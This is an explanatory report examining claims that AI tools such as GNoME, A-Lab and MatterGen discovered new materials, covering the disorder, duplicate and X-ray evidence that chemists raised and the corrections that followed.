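DeepMind also simplified the calculations by starting each one with the atoms' magnetic moments all aligned, because trying other arrangements would have taken too much computing time at this scale. The calculations could therefore overestimate the energy of a material whose moments alternate in its lowest-energy state. This error can put a crystal on the wrong side of the hull, whether the overestimated energy is its own or a competitor's.

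Merchant and colleagues list several of these limits as open problems, including competing structures, vibrations, disorder and whether chemists can make the compounds. They call the crystals stable with respect to the hull, which accurately describes what DFT tested. The announcement went further and said that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity".

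Berkeley Lab (2023) called DeepMind's contribution the biggest addition of stability data by one group since the Materials Project began. Adding the data has taken years. In *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, the project's team told Ballmer it would begin with about 119,000 crystals that initially appeared stable in calculations with the r²SCAN functional. The Materials Project's *Database Versions* page lists 117,000 as available after a June 2026 release, with the rest to follow. r²SCAN is a better functional, which makes their energies more reliable, but the calculations still assume ordered crystals, so they can't resolve the objections about disorder that chemists have raised since 2024.

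## 2024 to 2026: Chemists check GNoME's list

In April 2024, two chemists in Santa Barbara published a detailed review of GNoME's predictions. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, judged the predicted compounds by three criteria. A compound should be credible, meaning that chemists could make it, and novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of a known compound. It should also show some sign of being useful, or they would not call it a material. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

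They first read 250 of the 2,047 entries then in the Materials Project's GNoME Explorer, looking for obvious problems. The faulty compounds they singled out show the kinds of errors that can occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Next they compared the symmetry of all 384,870 crystals in DeepMind's published file of stable structures with that of known crystals. Finally they drew ten entries from that file at random and searched for each structure in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

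### Compounds that looked wrong

| Predicted compound | Cheetham and Seshadri's objection |
|---|---|
| TbSmF₃₀ | Far more fluorine than the metals can bind |
| AcPO₃ | Actinium is intensely radioactive and almost unobtainable |
| K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ | Nearly the same structure as the known K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ |
| AcEr₃B₂₄ | A well-known boride structure, with actinium and erbium in an unlikely fixed order |
| TbSmSeO₂ | The structure of the known La₂SeO₂, with terbium and samarium in an unlikely fixed order |

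If each metal in TbSmF₃₀ had a charge of +3 and each fluorine −1, the total would be 6 − 30 = −24 instead of zero. Much of the fluorine in the predicted crystal is F₂ molecules, which no known fluoride contains. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect an error in the calculated energies, because DFT has trouble with elements that are gases. If DFT makes fluorine gas look less stable than it is, a crystal that merely traps fluorine can fall below the convex hull.

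In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, gave an even plainer example, H₂O₁₁, which he thought most high-school students would reject. DeepMind had relaxed the charge-balance rule, which would have excluded both formulas. But a strict version of the rule would also have excluded Li₁₅Si₄, which exists.

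GNoME's list also includes many radioactive compounds that hardly anybody could use. Of its entries, 18,138 (4.7%) contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, and another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the total to 10.8%. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium's longest-lived isotope. The predictions may well be correct, since actinium usually forms the same structures as lanthanum. Still, DeepMind could have removed these compounds with a simple filter on the elements.

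K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ may also be a correct prediction. Arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, so a chemist could have guessed it from the known phosphate. DeepMind told 404 Media that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design, and that it stood by "all claims" in the paper. This partly answers the complaint about familiar structures, since Cheetham and Seshadri accept that a new composition in a known structure can be a new compound. But a list full of easy guesses goes less far beyond chemists' intuition than DeepMind suggested.

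### How one mixture becomes several compounds

Cheetham and Seshadri most often found fault with crystals containing two or more similar metals. Rare earths such as terbium and samarium usually have the same charge and are nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they tend to share sites at random, which DFT can't represent.

Suppose that A and B are two such metals and that AX and BX are known compounds with the same structure. A chemist who heats them together gets one material, in which A and B are scattered over the metal sites in whatever ratio the chemist chose. DFT has to use a repeating unit with a definite atom on each site. A unit with four metal sites allows five formulas:

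| Metals in the repeating unit | Formula | Status in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 A | AX | Known |
| 3 A and 1 B | A₃BX₄ | New compound |
| 2 A and 2 B | ABX₂ | New compound |
| 1 A and 3 B | AB₃X₄ | New compound |
| 4 B | BX | Known |

If each of the three mixed formulas has an ordered arrangement with slightly lower energy than its competitors, the list gains three stable compounds, although the chemist would see one mixture in three proportions. Larger units allow many more mixed formulas. With 20 metal sites, two metals can form 19, and three metals can form 171 that contain all three.

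The energy differences can be tiny, and heat favours the mixture. Suppose ordered A₃BX₄ is 0.002 eV per atom more stable than separate AX and BX, and a random mixture has the same energy as the separate compounds. The ordered crystal is then more stable than the mixture only below about −190 °C, where atoms in a solid practically never change places.

Fixing similar metals in place also makes a crystal less symmetrical. Most known crystals have a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. Among the 24 most common symmetry types in the ICSD, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. In GNoME's list, the four most common types all lack one, and together they account for about 34%. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute the difference mainly to artificial ordering. Artificial ordering also casts doubt on DeepMind's count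 of 45,500 new prototypes, because fixing similar metals in place can make a known pattern nominally new. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some new structure types, but not many.

The ten random entries fit this explanation. One was Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar pairs of elements, and niobium probably mixes with them too. Counting all three as one metal gives 16 atoms of that metal, 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen. This 4:2:1 ratio gives Zr₄Ir₂N, a compound chemists already knew.

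Cheetham and Seshadri found a related known structure for all ten. If fewer than 74% of the entries on the list had one, the chance of finding one for all ten would be less than 5%. Ten entries are enough to show that related structures are common, if one accepts the two chemists' judgement of what counts as related. That judgement was sometimes generous. They matched Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ with a known compound of germanium, niobium and rhodium, which shares only niobium with it, and called it impressive that GNoME could find new compositions of this type.

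The chemists thought the underlying approach was sound and the overall compositions were credible. They had not yet found a strikingly novel compound in the list, but they expected it to contain some.

### An estimate of 80 to 84%

The idea that similar metals mix is also an expert rule with exceptions. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well it holds in the ICSD, where 47% of about 220,000 structures have some kind of disorder. Elements that share sites are usually similar, and rare earths share sites especially often. But many similar elements do not, so similar size and attraction for electrons were not enough to predict mixing.

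The team therefore trained a neural network to predict disorder from a chemical formula. They used 118,684 ICSD structures measured at room temperature and normal pressure, of which 35% had elements sharing a site. They left out crystals with positional disorder, in which atoms are missing from some sites or spread over several places. The network takes in a formula one element at a time, each with its proportion, and outputs the probability that some of the elements share a site.

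The team held back 30% of the structures for testing, and the network classified 90% of those correctly. Answering "ordered" every time would have scored 65%, and a simpler method based only on the pair of elements most likely to mix scored 75%. The 90% may slightly overstate the network's accuracy, because the team divided the structures at random and many share a formula, so the training data could have included some of the test formulas.

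The team then applied the network to 554,054 GNoME crystals, a larger set that includes some up to 0.001 eV per atom above the hull. The network classified 84% as disordered with a probability threshold of 50%, and 80% with a threshold of 70%. For the Materials Project's entries without a match in the ICSD, the same thresholds gave 47% and 39%. One reason for the gap is that a larger share of GNoME's formulas have four or more elements, and a crystal with more elements is more likely to contain two that can mix.

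The range of 80 to 84% reflects only the choice of threshold. The larger uncertainty, as Jakob and colleagues acknowledge, is that GNoME's formulas are very different from those the network was trained on. With the stricter threshold, the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered test crystals as disordered. If that error rate holds for GNoME, a flagged share of 80% implies that at least 79% of its crystals are disordered. If the rate is ten times higher, at least 60% are. The network also does not account for positional disorder, so the total could be higher.

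As a check, the team ran the network on Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries, and it classified nine as disordered. The exception contains actinium, and the ICSD has few compounds of such elements for the network to learn from. This shows that the network's results agree with the judgment of two experienced chemists, but nobody had made the ten compounds.

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues reported a laboratory test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They melted elements together in an electric arc to try to make 34 compounds that other databases list as stable or nearly stable. The network gave 14 of them a probability of disorder above 50%. The team could not identify the predicted ordered crystal for any of these 14, and classed nine of the products as disordered versions of it. For three of those nine, the X-ray pattern fitted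 the ordered structure equally well, so the count could change slightly. Of the other 20 compounds, eight formed an ordered crystal, either the predicted one or another arrangement of the same formula.

The 34 compounds are a small sample and did not come from GNoME's list. Still, this result is better evidence for the network than its agreement with chemists, because most of the compounds had never been made before. Order alone does not ensure success, since 12 of the 20 compounds less likely to be disordered failed. Most of those 12 samples separated into several other compounds.

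### Cubuk's signpost

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author on the GNoME paper, had left DeepMind to found a materials company by the time he spoke to Nature in 2025. He accepted that many of the predicted ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered, and said GNoME was mainly meant to point researchers to compounds worth investigating.

This is a reasonable defence of the list as a research tool. A disordered mixture can be useful, and calculations on an ordered version give some idea of its properties. But Johannes Margraf, who worked on the disorder estimate, notes that ignoring disorder can make a poor material look promising or hide a good one. Several entries can also correspond to the same mixture, so the list offers fewer distinct materials to investigate than it has entries.

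Cubuk's comparison to a signpost is also much more modest than DeepMind's original description. In the title of its announcement, DeepMind said that researchers had discovered millions of new materials. It had already softened its claim in its statement to 404 Media, where it referred to "candidate materials" instead of the paper's stable materials known to humanity.

### Counting duplicates

Daniel Widdowson and Vitaliy Kurlin at the University of Liverpool, who compare crystals purely by geometry, made a separate criticism. In *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate the materials space* (2024), they wanted a test of novelty that nobody could evade by shifting atoms slightly or describing the same crystal with a different repeating unit.

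Their method ignores which element each atom is and treats every atom as a point. For each atom in the repeating unit, a program lists the distances to its nearest neighbours, usually 100. To compare two crystals, it pairs up their atoms so that the lists match as closely as possible. It then finds the largest difference within each pair of lists and averages these differences to get a score. Identical arrangements score zero, and small shifts of the atoms can raise the score only a little.

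The method can often tell compounds apart without knowing their elements, because atoms of different elements usually settle at different distances. Sodium chloride and silver chloride have the same arrangement of atoms, but Widdowson and Kurlin report in *Ultra-fast detection of (near-)duplicate structures across major crystal databases* that nearest neighbours are 2.82 ångströms apart in the first and 2.77 in the second. The method can distinguish the two salts by that distance alone.

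In December 2025, the chemistry magazine C&EN covered the Liverpool group's findings on GNoME. Its article, *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, reported 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, along with 43 triplets and one set of four. The 1,224 appears to include the pairs within the larger sets, since the group itself counted 1,089 separate pairs, 43 triplets and one set of four. A triplet contains three pairs and a set of four contains six, so the total is 1,089 + 129 + 6 = 1,224.

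Deleting the surplus copies would remove 1,178 entries, about 0.3% of the list, so the exact duplicates barely affect DeepMind's total. But they suggest that nobody ran a basic check before publishing the list. *Thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases* (Anosova, 2026) shows two identical files in which pairs of sodium atoms occupy the same point, which is physically impossible.

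Another of Anosova's examples involves both duplication and disorder. Nine entries have identical geometry to every digit but different formulas, including Tb₆Ho₁₄Cd₆Ru₂, Y₆Ho₁₄Cd₆Ru₂ and Tb₃Y₃Ho₁₄Cd₆Ru₂. Each formula has 20 rare-earth atoms, 6 cadmium atoms and 2 ruthenium atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri had identified a tenth formula, with the same proportions, as a likely case of disorder. If the rare earths mix, all of these are probably versions of one material. Even if they don't, the relaxation step in DFT should have moved the atoms at least slightly differently in each. Widdowson told C&EN that, for this reason, swapping elements can be expected to produce near-duplicates, but exact duplicates are hard to justify.

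### What "more than 10%" counts

C&EN also reported that more than 10% of GNoME's stable crystals may be near-duplicates of existing ones. The share depends heavily on how near is near enough. Anosova gives the number of GNoME crystals with a match in each of two databases:

| Difference allowed | Match in the ICSD | Match in the Materials Project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 Å | 757 (0.2%) | 848 (0.2%) |
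| 0.01 Å | 2,454 (0.6%) | 3,457 (0.9%) |
| 0.03 Å | 13,165 (3.4%) | 24,416 (6.3%) |

The two columns overlap because the Materials Project took many of its structures from the ICSD. At 0.01 Å, the group's usual limit for a near-duplicate, fewer than 2% of GNoME's crystals have a match in either database. Anosova's figures do exceed 10% when GNoME's entries are compared with one another. With all dimensions and coordinates rounded to 0.1 Å, 43,624 entries, or 11.3%, coincide with at least one other. Those would be duplicates within the list, not copies of known crystals.

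A geometric match does not always mean that a compound was already known, either. GNoME's LiScPdPt matches HfInCu₂ from the ICSD to within 0.0001 Å, but they are different compounds with no element in common. In many simple crystals, symmetry fixes the position of every atom and only the overall size can vary. If a thousand such crystals had sizes spread over 1 Å, neighboring sizes would differ by about 0.001 Å on average, so some unrelated crystals will match by chance. Chance can't explain the matches for the nine rare-earth entries, which have 28 atoms in each formula.

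Disorder is therefore a bigger problem for GNoME's claims than the duplicates are. It may affect four-fifths of the list, and it concerns whether the predicted crystals can exist under ordinary conditions.

C&EN wrote that the *Nature* paper was facing calls for retraction. As of November 2026, there was no sign that the journal had acted on them. Di Gianluca and colleagues cited the paper that month without a retraction or correction notice, though they did cite a published correction to the paper on Berkeley's robotic laboratory.

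### Repeated entries in experimental databases

The Liverpool group had found near-duplicates in databases of measured crystals too, and crystallographers replied that these are often legitimate. *Duplicate dilemma*, an article from the International Union of Crystallography, gives several reasons for publishing a structure twice. A researcher may measure a crystal again at higher resolution to study how its electrons are distributed, or reanalyse old data with a better model. The article is about experimental databases, in particular the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds more than 1.4 million organic and metal-organic crystals.

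Repeated entries are defensible in a database of measurements because a second measurement is new evidence. When two laboratories independently find the same structure, it becomes more certain, so the database should keep both results. A second copy of a predicted structure adds no such evidence, because no one has measured anything. GNoME's list also served as a count of discoveries, so every repetition inflated the total. Nobody presents each entry in the ICSD as a new material. When Jakob and colleagues examined that database, its 219,719 structures had only 138,426 different compositions.

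Widdowson and Kurlin also found suspicious repetition in experimental databases. Some measured crystals had almost identical geometry but different elements, and five journals were investigating them. The geometry of two real crystals made of different elements should not match to nearly the last decimal place, and the same reasoning applies to GNoME's nine rare-earth entries.

### What synthesis has confirmed

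DeepMind told Nature in 2025 that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of GNoME's compounds. This figure appears to refer to the 736 matches in the original paper, which the team had counted in January 2023. If so, DeepMind was not reporting any increase since publication. The matches remain the best evidence that at least some of the ordered crystals on the list are real.

DeepMind also said that GNoME's structures had helped to guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds, which might be useful in optoelectronics and energy storage. These are more promising as confirmations after publication, since chemists already had the predictions when they made the compounds. But "helped to guide" could mean that the chemists made exactly what GNoME predicted or only something close to it. Either way, several compounds can't show how reliable the whole list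 is, and no one appears to have tried to synthesize a random sample of the materials on it.

Later checks have most undermined the claim of an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Its count of known materials included proposed crystals, most of which probably can't be made in the ordered form that DFT found stable. Applying the disorder estimate to the 381,000 leaves between 61,000 and 76,000 ordered crystals, which is still more than the 48,000 on the hull before GNoME. The list could therefore be a large addition, though not a tenfold one, and the test by Di Gianluca and colleagues suggests that many of the remaining crystals would not form either.

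GNoME found hundreds of thousands of ordered structures that DFT places on the hull, and found them far more efficiently than earlier searches did. Critics have not refuted this narrower claim by DeepMind, except for a small share of exact duplicates and faulty entries. Cheetham and Seshadri's judgment that the compositions are credible also supports it.

The usefulness of the listed materials is almost entirely untested. Cheetham and Seshadri doubted the examples that the GNoME paper gave from its 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, because those examples contain "soft" negative ions. Soft ions, such as those of tellurium and iodine, let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage. Oxygen and fluorine ions withstand the voltage but hold lithium more tightly. The objection rests on another expert rule, which could have exceptions among the 528.

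## 2023 to 2026: Compounds made in the laboratory, and what the X-ray data showed

A chemist who tries to make a predicted crystal usually ends up with a powder and has to work out what is in it. Twice since 2023, researchers have announced that they had made new computer-predicted compounds, and other chemists have examined the same X-ray data and disagreed. One case involves a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, and the other involves MatterGen, Microsoft's program for generating crystal structures.

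### What X-rays reveal about a powder

The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers, and each layer reflects a small part of an X-ray beam. At most angles, the reflections from different layers are out of step and cancel. They reinforce one another when the extra path to each deeper layer and back is a whole number of wavelengths. For one wavelength, this happens when

λ = 2*d* sin *θ*

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the spacing of the layers and *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so some of them always lie at the right angle, and the detector records a peak. Chemists give its position as 2*θ*, the angle through which the beam turns.

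The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers. Their heights depend on which atoms are where, because electrons scatter the X-rays and heavier elements have more electrons.

X-ray diffraction can distinguish an ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, from a disordered one. The crystal's repeating unit is a cube with edges of 4.203 ångströms, and the layers of atoms parallel to a face are half that distance apart. If magnesium and nickel share their sites at random, all these layers are the same on average, and X-rays from the usual copper source (λ = 1.541 ångströms) give a peak at 43.0°. If the metals are ordered, nickel fills half the metal sites in every second layer and none in the layers between. The pattern then repeats every two layers, which adds a peak at 21.1°. If that peak is missing, the crystal doesn't have the predicted order.

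The test works well for these two metals because nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12. The height of the extra peak depends on the square of the difference, so iron and cobalt, which differ by one electron, would give a peak about 256 times weaker in the same arrangement. This is why Di Gianluca and colleagues could not tell whether iron and cobalt were ordered in two of their compounds, where the extra peaks would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest peak.

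Crystals can also be partly ordered. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) describes order and disorder as the ends of a continuous range. Diffraction peaks show the average arrangement over many atoms, so in a crystal that looks random on average, certain elements may still sit next to each other more often than chance would produce.

### How a model can fit and still be wrong

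In Rietveld refinement, a program fits a model of the sample to the measured pattern. It can change the size of the repeating unit, the positions of the atoms, how much they vibrate and what share of a site each element occupies. For a mixture, it also adjusts the proportion of each compound.

A model with more adjustable parameters will usually fit the X-ray data better, even if it is wrong. A single score for the mismatch also doesn't show what is causing it. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that slightly wrong peak shapes can worsen the score as much as a peak missing from the model. The peak shapes hardly matter, but the missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong. They also argue that researchers who claim to have made a new compound must show that it explains the data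 better than any known compound or mixture that could have formed from the same ingredients.

### A robotic laboratory in Berkeley

In November 2023, the same month as GNoME's announcement, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

The team chose the 58 targets from the Materials Project and cross-checked them against a database from DeepMind. According to DFT calculations, 50 were stable and the other eight were less than 0.01 eV per atom above the convex hull. The targets also had to be stable in air, because the robots handle materials in open air. For 52 of the targets, the team knew of no earlier report that anyone had made them.

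The supplement to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives a Materials Project number for every remaining target, so A-Lab's results can't provide a success rate for GNoME's list. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also treats the disputes over that list and over A-Lab as separate. Some later papers, including *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026), loosely call A-Lab's targets GNoME compounds.

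A program trained on published recipes chose the ingredients by analogy. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, it first proposed the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. It then searched 28,598 compounds with known recipes for similar ones, picked BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, and adapted its recipe by replacing barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second program suggested temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground the product and measured its X-ray pattern.

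If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the failed attempts to choose a better recipe. The first five sets of ingredients for CaFe₂P₂O₉ all turned into the same two phosphates, which would release only 0.008 eV per atom when they combined into the target. A sixth set formed a different intermediate, which would release 0.077 eV per atom, and produced a sample that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

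Of 355 recipes, 130 produced their target. Some failures revealed errors in the DFT calculations. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ gave LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT had wrongly rated as very unstable. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, the target would no longer have been on the hull. Across the targets, the team saw no clear link between calculated stability and successful synthesis.

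### How the laboratory identified its products

A-Lab identified its products with neural networks trained to recognise compounds by their X-ray patterns. The targets had no measured patterns, so the team simulated patterns from the DFT structures. DFT overestimates the size of crystals by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks, so another set of networks corrected the sizes first.

Another program then did the Rietveld refinement. According to the corrected supplement, it had learned by trial and error, rewarded for reducing the mismatch in as few steps as possible. The team trained it on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Many of A-Lab's targets were far more complicated.

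The program adjusted the size of the repeating unit, the proportions of the compounds and some properties of the sample and its grains. It didn't adjust which elements shared a site, so it could not detect disorder in a crystal by itself. The team refined a disordered version of some targets when it suspected disorder had caused a poor fit.

### Leeman and colleagues' critique

Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave, who also criticised GNoME's predictions, led the critique of A-Lab. It first appeared as a preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*, on January 8, 2024, less than six weeks after the original paper. The team reconstructed A-Lab's data from the published graphs and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

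By their count, the 41 successes included seven samples in which the target made up less than half of the product. They classified the errors in the other 34, plus two compounds that A-Lab's researchers had finished by hand:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
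| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correct, but someone had already reported it | 3 |

Some compounds have several errors, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ has none. Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab had made this compound and two others as predicted, which would be 5% of the targets. All three had appeared in publications or databases by the time the A-Lab paper came out. CaFe₂P₂O₉ was reported as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

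The case against Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds finished by hand, is strong. The peak at 21.1° is missing, so magnesium and nickel don't have the predicted order. The size of the repeating unit also reveals what the sample is. Magnesium oxide has a cube edge of 4.214 ångströms and nickel oxide one of 4.172, and mixtures of the two fall in between, roughly in proportion to their composition. The measured 4.203 corresponds to

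(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26% nickel

which is close to the 25% in the formula. The sample therefore had the intended composition, but it was a disordered mixture of a kind that chemists had studied for decades. The A-Lab team's own structure file for this compound has the two metals sharing sites.

For Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, an ordered structure would produce a strong peak at 17.9°, which the data also lack. The Ba₂ZrSnO₆ sample seems to have been a mixture, since Leeman and colleagues could explain its X-ray pattern with two of the starting materials and two known compounds.

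The evidence for disorder is weaker where order would barely change the X-ray pattern. A known disordered compound and a little nickel oxide fit the data for MgTi₂NiO₆ well, but the predicted ordered crystal would look almost the same. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal order is at 9.3°, and A-Lab's measurements started at 10°. Here, Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound because it explains the data without assuming anything new. This is a good reason not to announce a discovery, but it doesn't prove that the sample was disordered. They say that their fits are not definitive and that chemists may yet make some of the ordered crystals.

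Five of the targets were compounds of lead, antimony, oxygen and another metal, and chemists had described a disordered version of each in the 1980s. The compounds are related to Naples yellow, an ancient Egyptian pigment. In the tin compound, the tin and antimony atoms differ by only one electron, so powder X-ray diffraction can hardly show whether they are ordered.

Leeman and colleagues also used expert rules to decide how much evidence to require. Two of the targets, KBaGdWO₆ and KBaPrWO₆, have a predicted structure in which potassium and barium alternate in a pattern they had never seen in such crystals. They asked for clear evidence rather than rejecting the predictions on that basis, and they considered both fits to the X-ray data so poor as to be meaningless.

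Other work supports the point about disorder. Yamazaki and colleagues compared A-Lab's products with known crystals by symmetry and combined the results with the critics' matches. Of 35 compounds A-Lab had reported as successes, 22 had a known disordered counterpart, including three for which the critics had listed none. A match shows only that the disordered compound exists, so X-ray data are still needed to determine which version A-Lab made. In a more direct test cited by Leeman and colleagues, Yamamoto and colleagues worked out the structure of Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇ and found a different arrangement from the predicted one.

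### Ceder's reply and the correction

Leeman and colleagues report that Gerbrand Ceder's group, which runs A-Lab, conceded that the laboratory's work fell short of human standards. But the group maintained that A-Lab could quickly prove that a substance can be made, leaving chemists to improve the recipe and study the product. The group also said the compounds were "new to the A-lab", even if others had made them before.

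The original paper gives some support to this reading of "new". It defines the targets as new to the lab, meaning absent from the data used to train the recipe programs. But readers had good reason to take "novel" in its ordinary sense, because the paper's title refers to "novel materials" and the statement that 52 targets had no known earlier synthesis is about the scientific literature, not A-Lab's training data.

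In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported the result of checking the X-ray patterns by hand. Reviewers had assessed the new analysis.

| Change | Which side it supports |
|---|---|
| Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ removed, because it was in the training data by mistake | The critics, since it wasn't new even to A-Lab |
| Identification confirmed for 36 of the other 40 compounds | A-Lab, if a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success |
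| Four compounds inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone | The critics, who had asked for other measurements |
| "Novel" now means new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science | The critics, on their main conclusion |

The journal also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title. The success rate is now 36 of 57, or 63%, instead of 71%.

These 36 are a different group from the 36 in the critics' table, which left out the seven partial successes. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that the correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, whereas Leeman and colleagues required evidence of the predicted order. The two sides can therefore both be right about a sample if A-Lab made the intended mixture of elements but the atoms didn't take up the predicted arrangement. The disagreement over the poor fits is harder to resolve because it is about whether the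 compound was there at all.

The corrected supplement also lists earlier publications on each target or a closely related compound. Comparing that list with the results shows where A-Lab succeeded. The figures below include the four inconclusive compounds and the two that researchers finished by hand.

| Earlier publications | Targets | Reported as made |
|---|---|---|
| The same or a related compound | 44 | 38 |
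| None found | 13 | 4 |

A-Lab thus did much better where chemists had already made something similar. This is partly because it chose recipes by analogy, but it also fits the critics' view that many of the products were known disordered compounds. The four successes without a known relative would be the best candidates for real discoveries. But Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for three of them too poor to count as evidence, and the predicted pattern for the fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, is almost identical to that of a known nickel compound.

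### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

MatterGen's users can specify properties that a crystal should have. To demonstrate this, its developers had it design materials that strongly resist compression, and made one of them, TaCr₂O₆, from chromium metal and tantalum oxide. They reported in January 2025 that the product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same sites in a ratio of one to two, which gives the formula Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂.

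Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the product as Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, a compound that chemists first reported in 1971 and whose structure they determined in 1972. The 1972 structure was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check whether predictions were new. The training data also contained several ordered versions of the compound, which other researchers created to make DFT calculations possible.

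At first sight, the two published structures look different. A structure file usually gives the position of one oxygen atom, and symmetry determines the others. MatterGen's developers gave (0.197, 0.197, 0.5), in fractions of the edges of the repeating unit, whereas the 1972 structure, once rotated, has (0.295, 0.705, 0). Juelsholt rotated the older structure by 90° and wrote out all four oxygen positions for each:

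| Oxygen atom | MatterGen's developers | 1972 structure, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303, 0.697, 0 | 0.295, 0.705, 0 |
| 2 | 0.697, 0.303, 0 | 0.705, 0.295, 0 |
| 3 | 0.803, 0.803, 0.5 | 0.795, 0.795, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.197, 0.197, 0.5 | 0.205, 0.205, 0.5 |

No coordinate differs by more than 0.008, or about 0.04 ångströms, which is within the uncertainty of the measurement. Both structures have metal atoms at the corners and centre of the repeating unit, and the lengths of its edges agree to within 0.6%. The two compounds therefore have the same arrangement of atoms, known as the rutile structure. Many metal oxides share this structure, so whether the two are the same compound also depends on their proportions of tantalum and chromium.

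Juelsholt found a mistake in this refinement. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens the peaks, especially at large angles. The developers' model set the parameters for this vibration to zero, which is physically impossible. This makes the calculated peaks too strong, and the program can compensate by replacing some tantalum, which has 73 electrons, with chromium, which has 24. The fit may then look reasonable even though the model contains too little tantalum.

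Juelsholt refitted the developers' data using a model in which the atoms vibrate. This gave a composition of Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ and more leftover chromium oxide, 10% of the sample by weight instead of 2%. A standard measure of misfit fell from 3.6 to 1.5, where 1 is ideal. The new model needed a correction for the X-ray instrument, but the developers had not published the instrument's details. Juelsholt therefore says this composition could also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again. Even with much smaller vibrations in the model, though, the tantalum share was 0.41, well above one third.

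The simple charge rule also favours the older compound. TaCrO₄, also written Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, balances exactly with the usual charges of +5 for tantalum, +3 for chromium and −2 for oxygen. TaCr₂O₆ adds up to 5 + 6 − 12 = −1. This imbalance can't rule out the prediction, because chromium has a charge of +4 in some oxides, including CrO₂.

In the abstract, Juelsholt calls the product identical to the 1971 compound, which slightly overstates the match. The refitted tantalum share is 0.43, with an uncertainty of 0.02, so it differs from the 1971 compound's 0.50 as well as from the predicted 0.33. The product is better described as another mixture in a series that chemists already knew, since tantalum and chromium form rutile oxides over a wide range of proportions. Whether a new mixture in such a series counts as a new material is contentious. The new proportions could matter if they worked better,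 but the developers measured a resistance to compression of 169 gigapascals, lower than the 1971 compound's 181.

Juelsholt did not contact MatterGen's developers before publishing. The developers had acknowledged the problem of disorder in their paper and had put their data online, which made the reanalysis possible. Juelsholt could not identify any known compounds among MatterGen's other published predictions, except some iron oxides that are probably ordered versions of disordered ones. The failed novelty check for TaCr₂O₆ therefore doesn't show that most of MatterGen's predictions are already known compounds.

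### Predictions that led to new compounds

Some predicted crystals do form as calculated. Di Gianluca and colleagues tested 34 compounds, and three of them (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si) were ordered, matched a structure that at least one database listed as stable, and had not been reported before. After a week at 1,000 °C, each made up more than 90% of its sample, compared with A-Lab's threshold of 50%. The team fitted both ordered and disordered models to its samples. After making them, it searched the literature again and found that three of its other successes were already known. One of these, YSnCu, was in the ICSD, although the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

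The databases often gave conflicting predictions. GdPt₂Ge formed the structure that one database rated most stable, but another had predicted a different structure. Of 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

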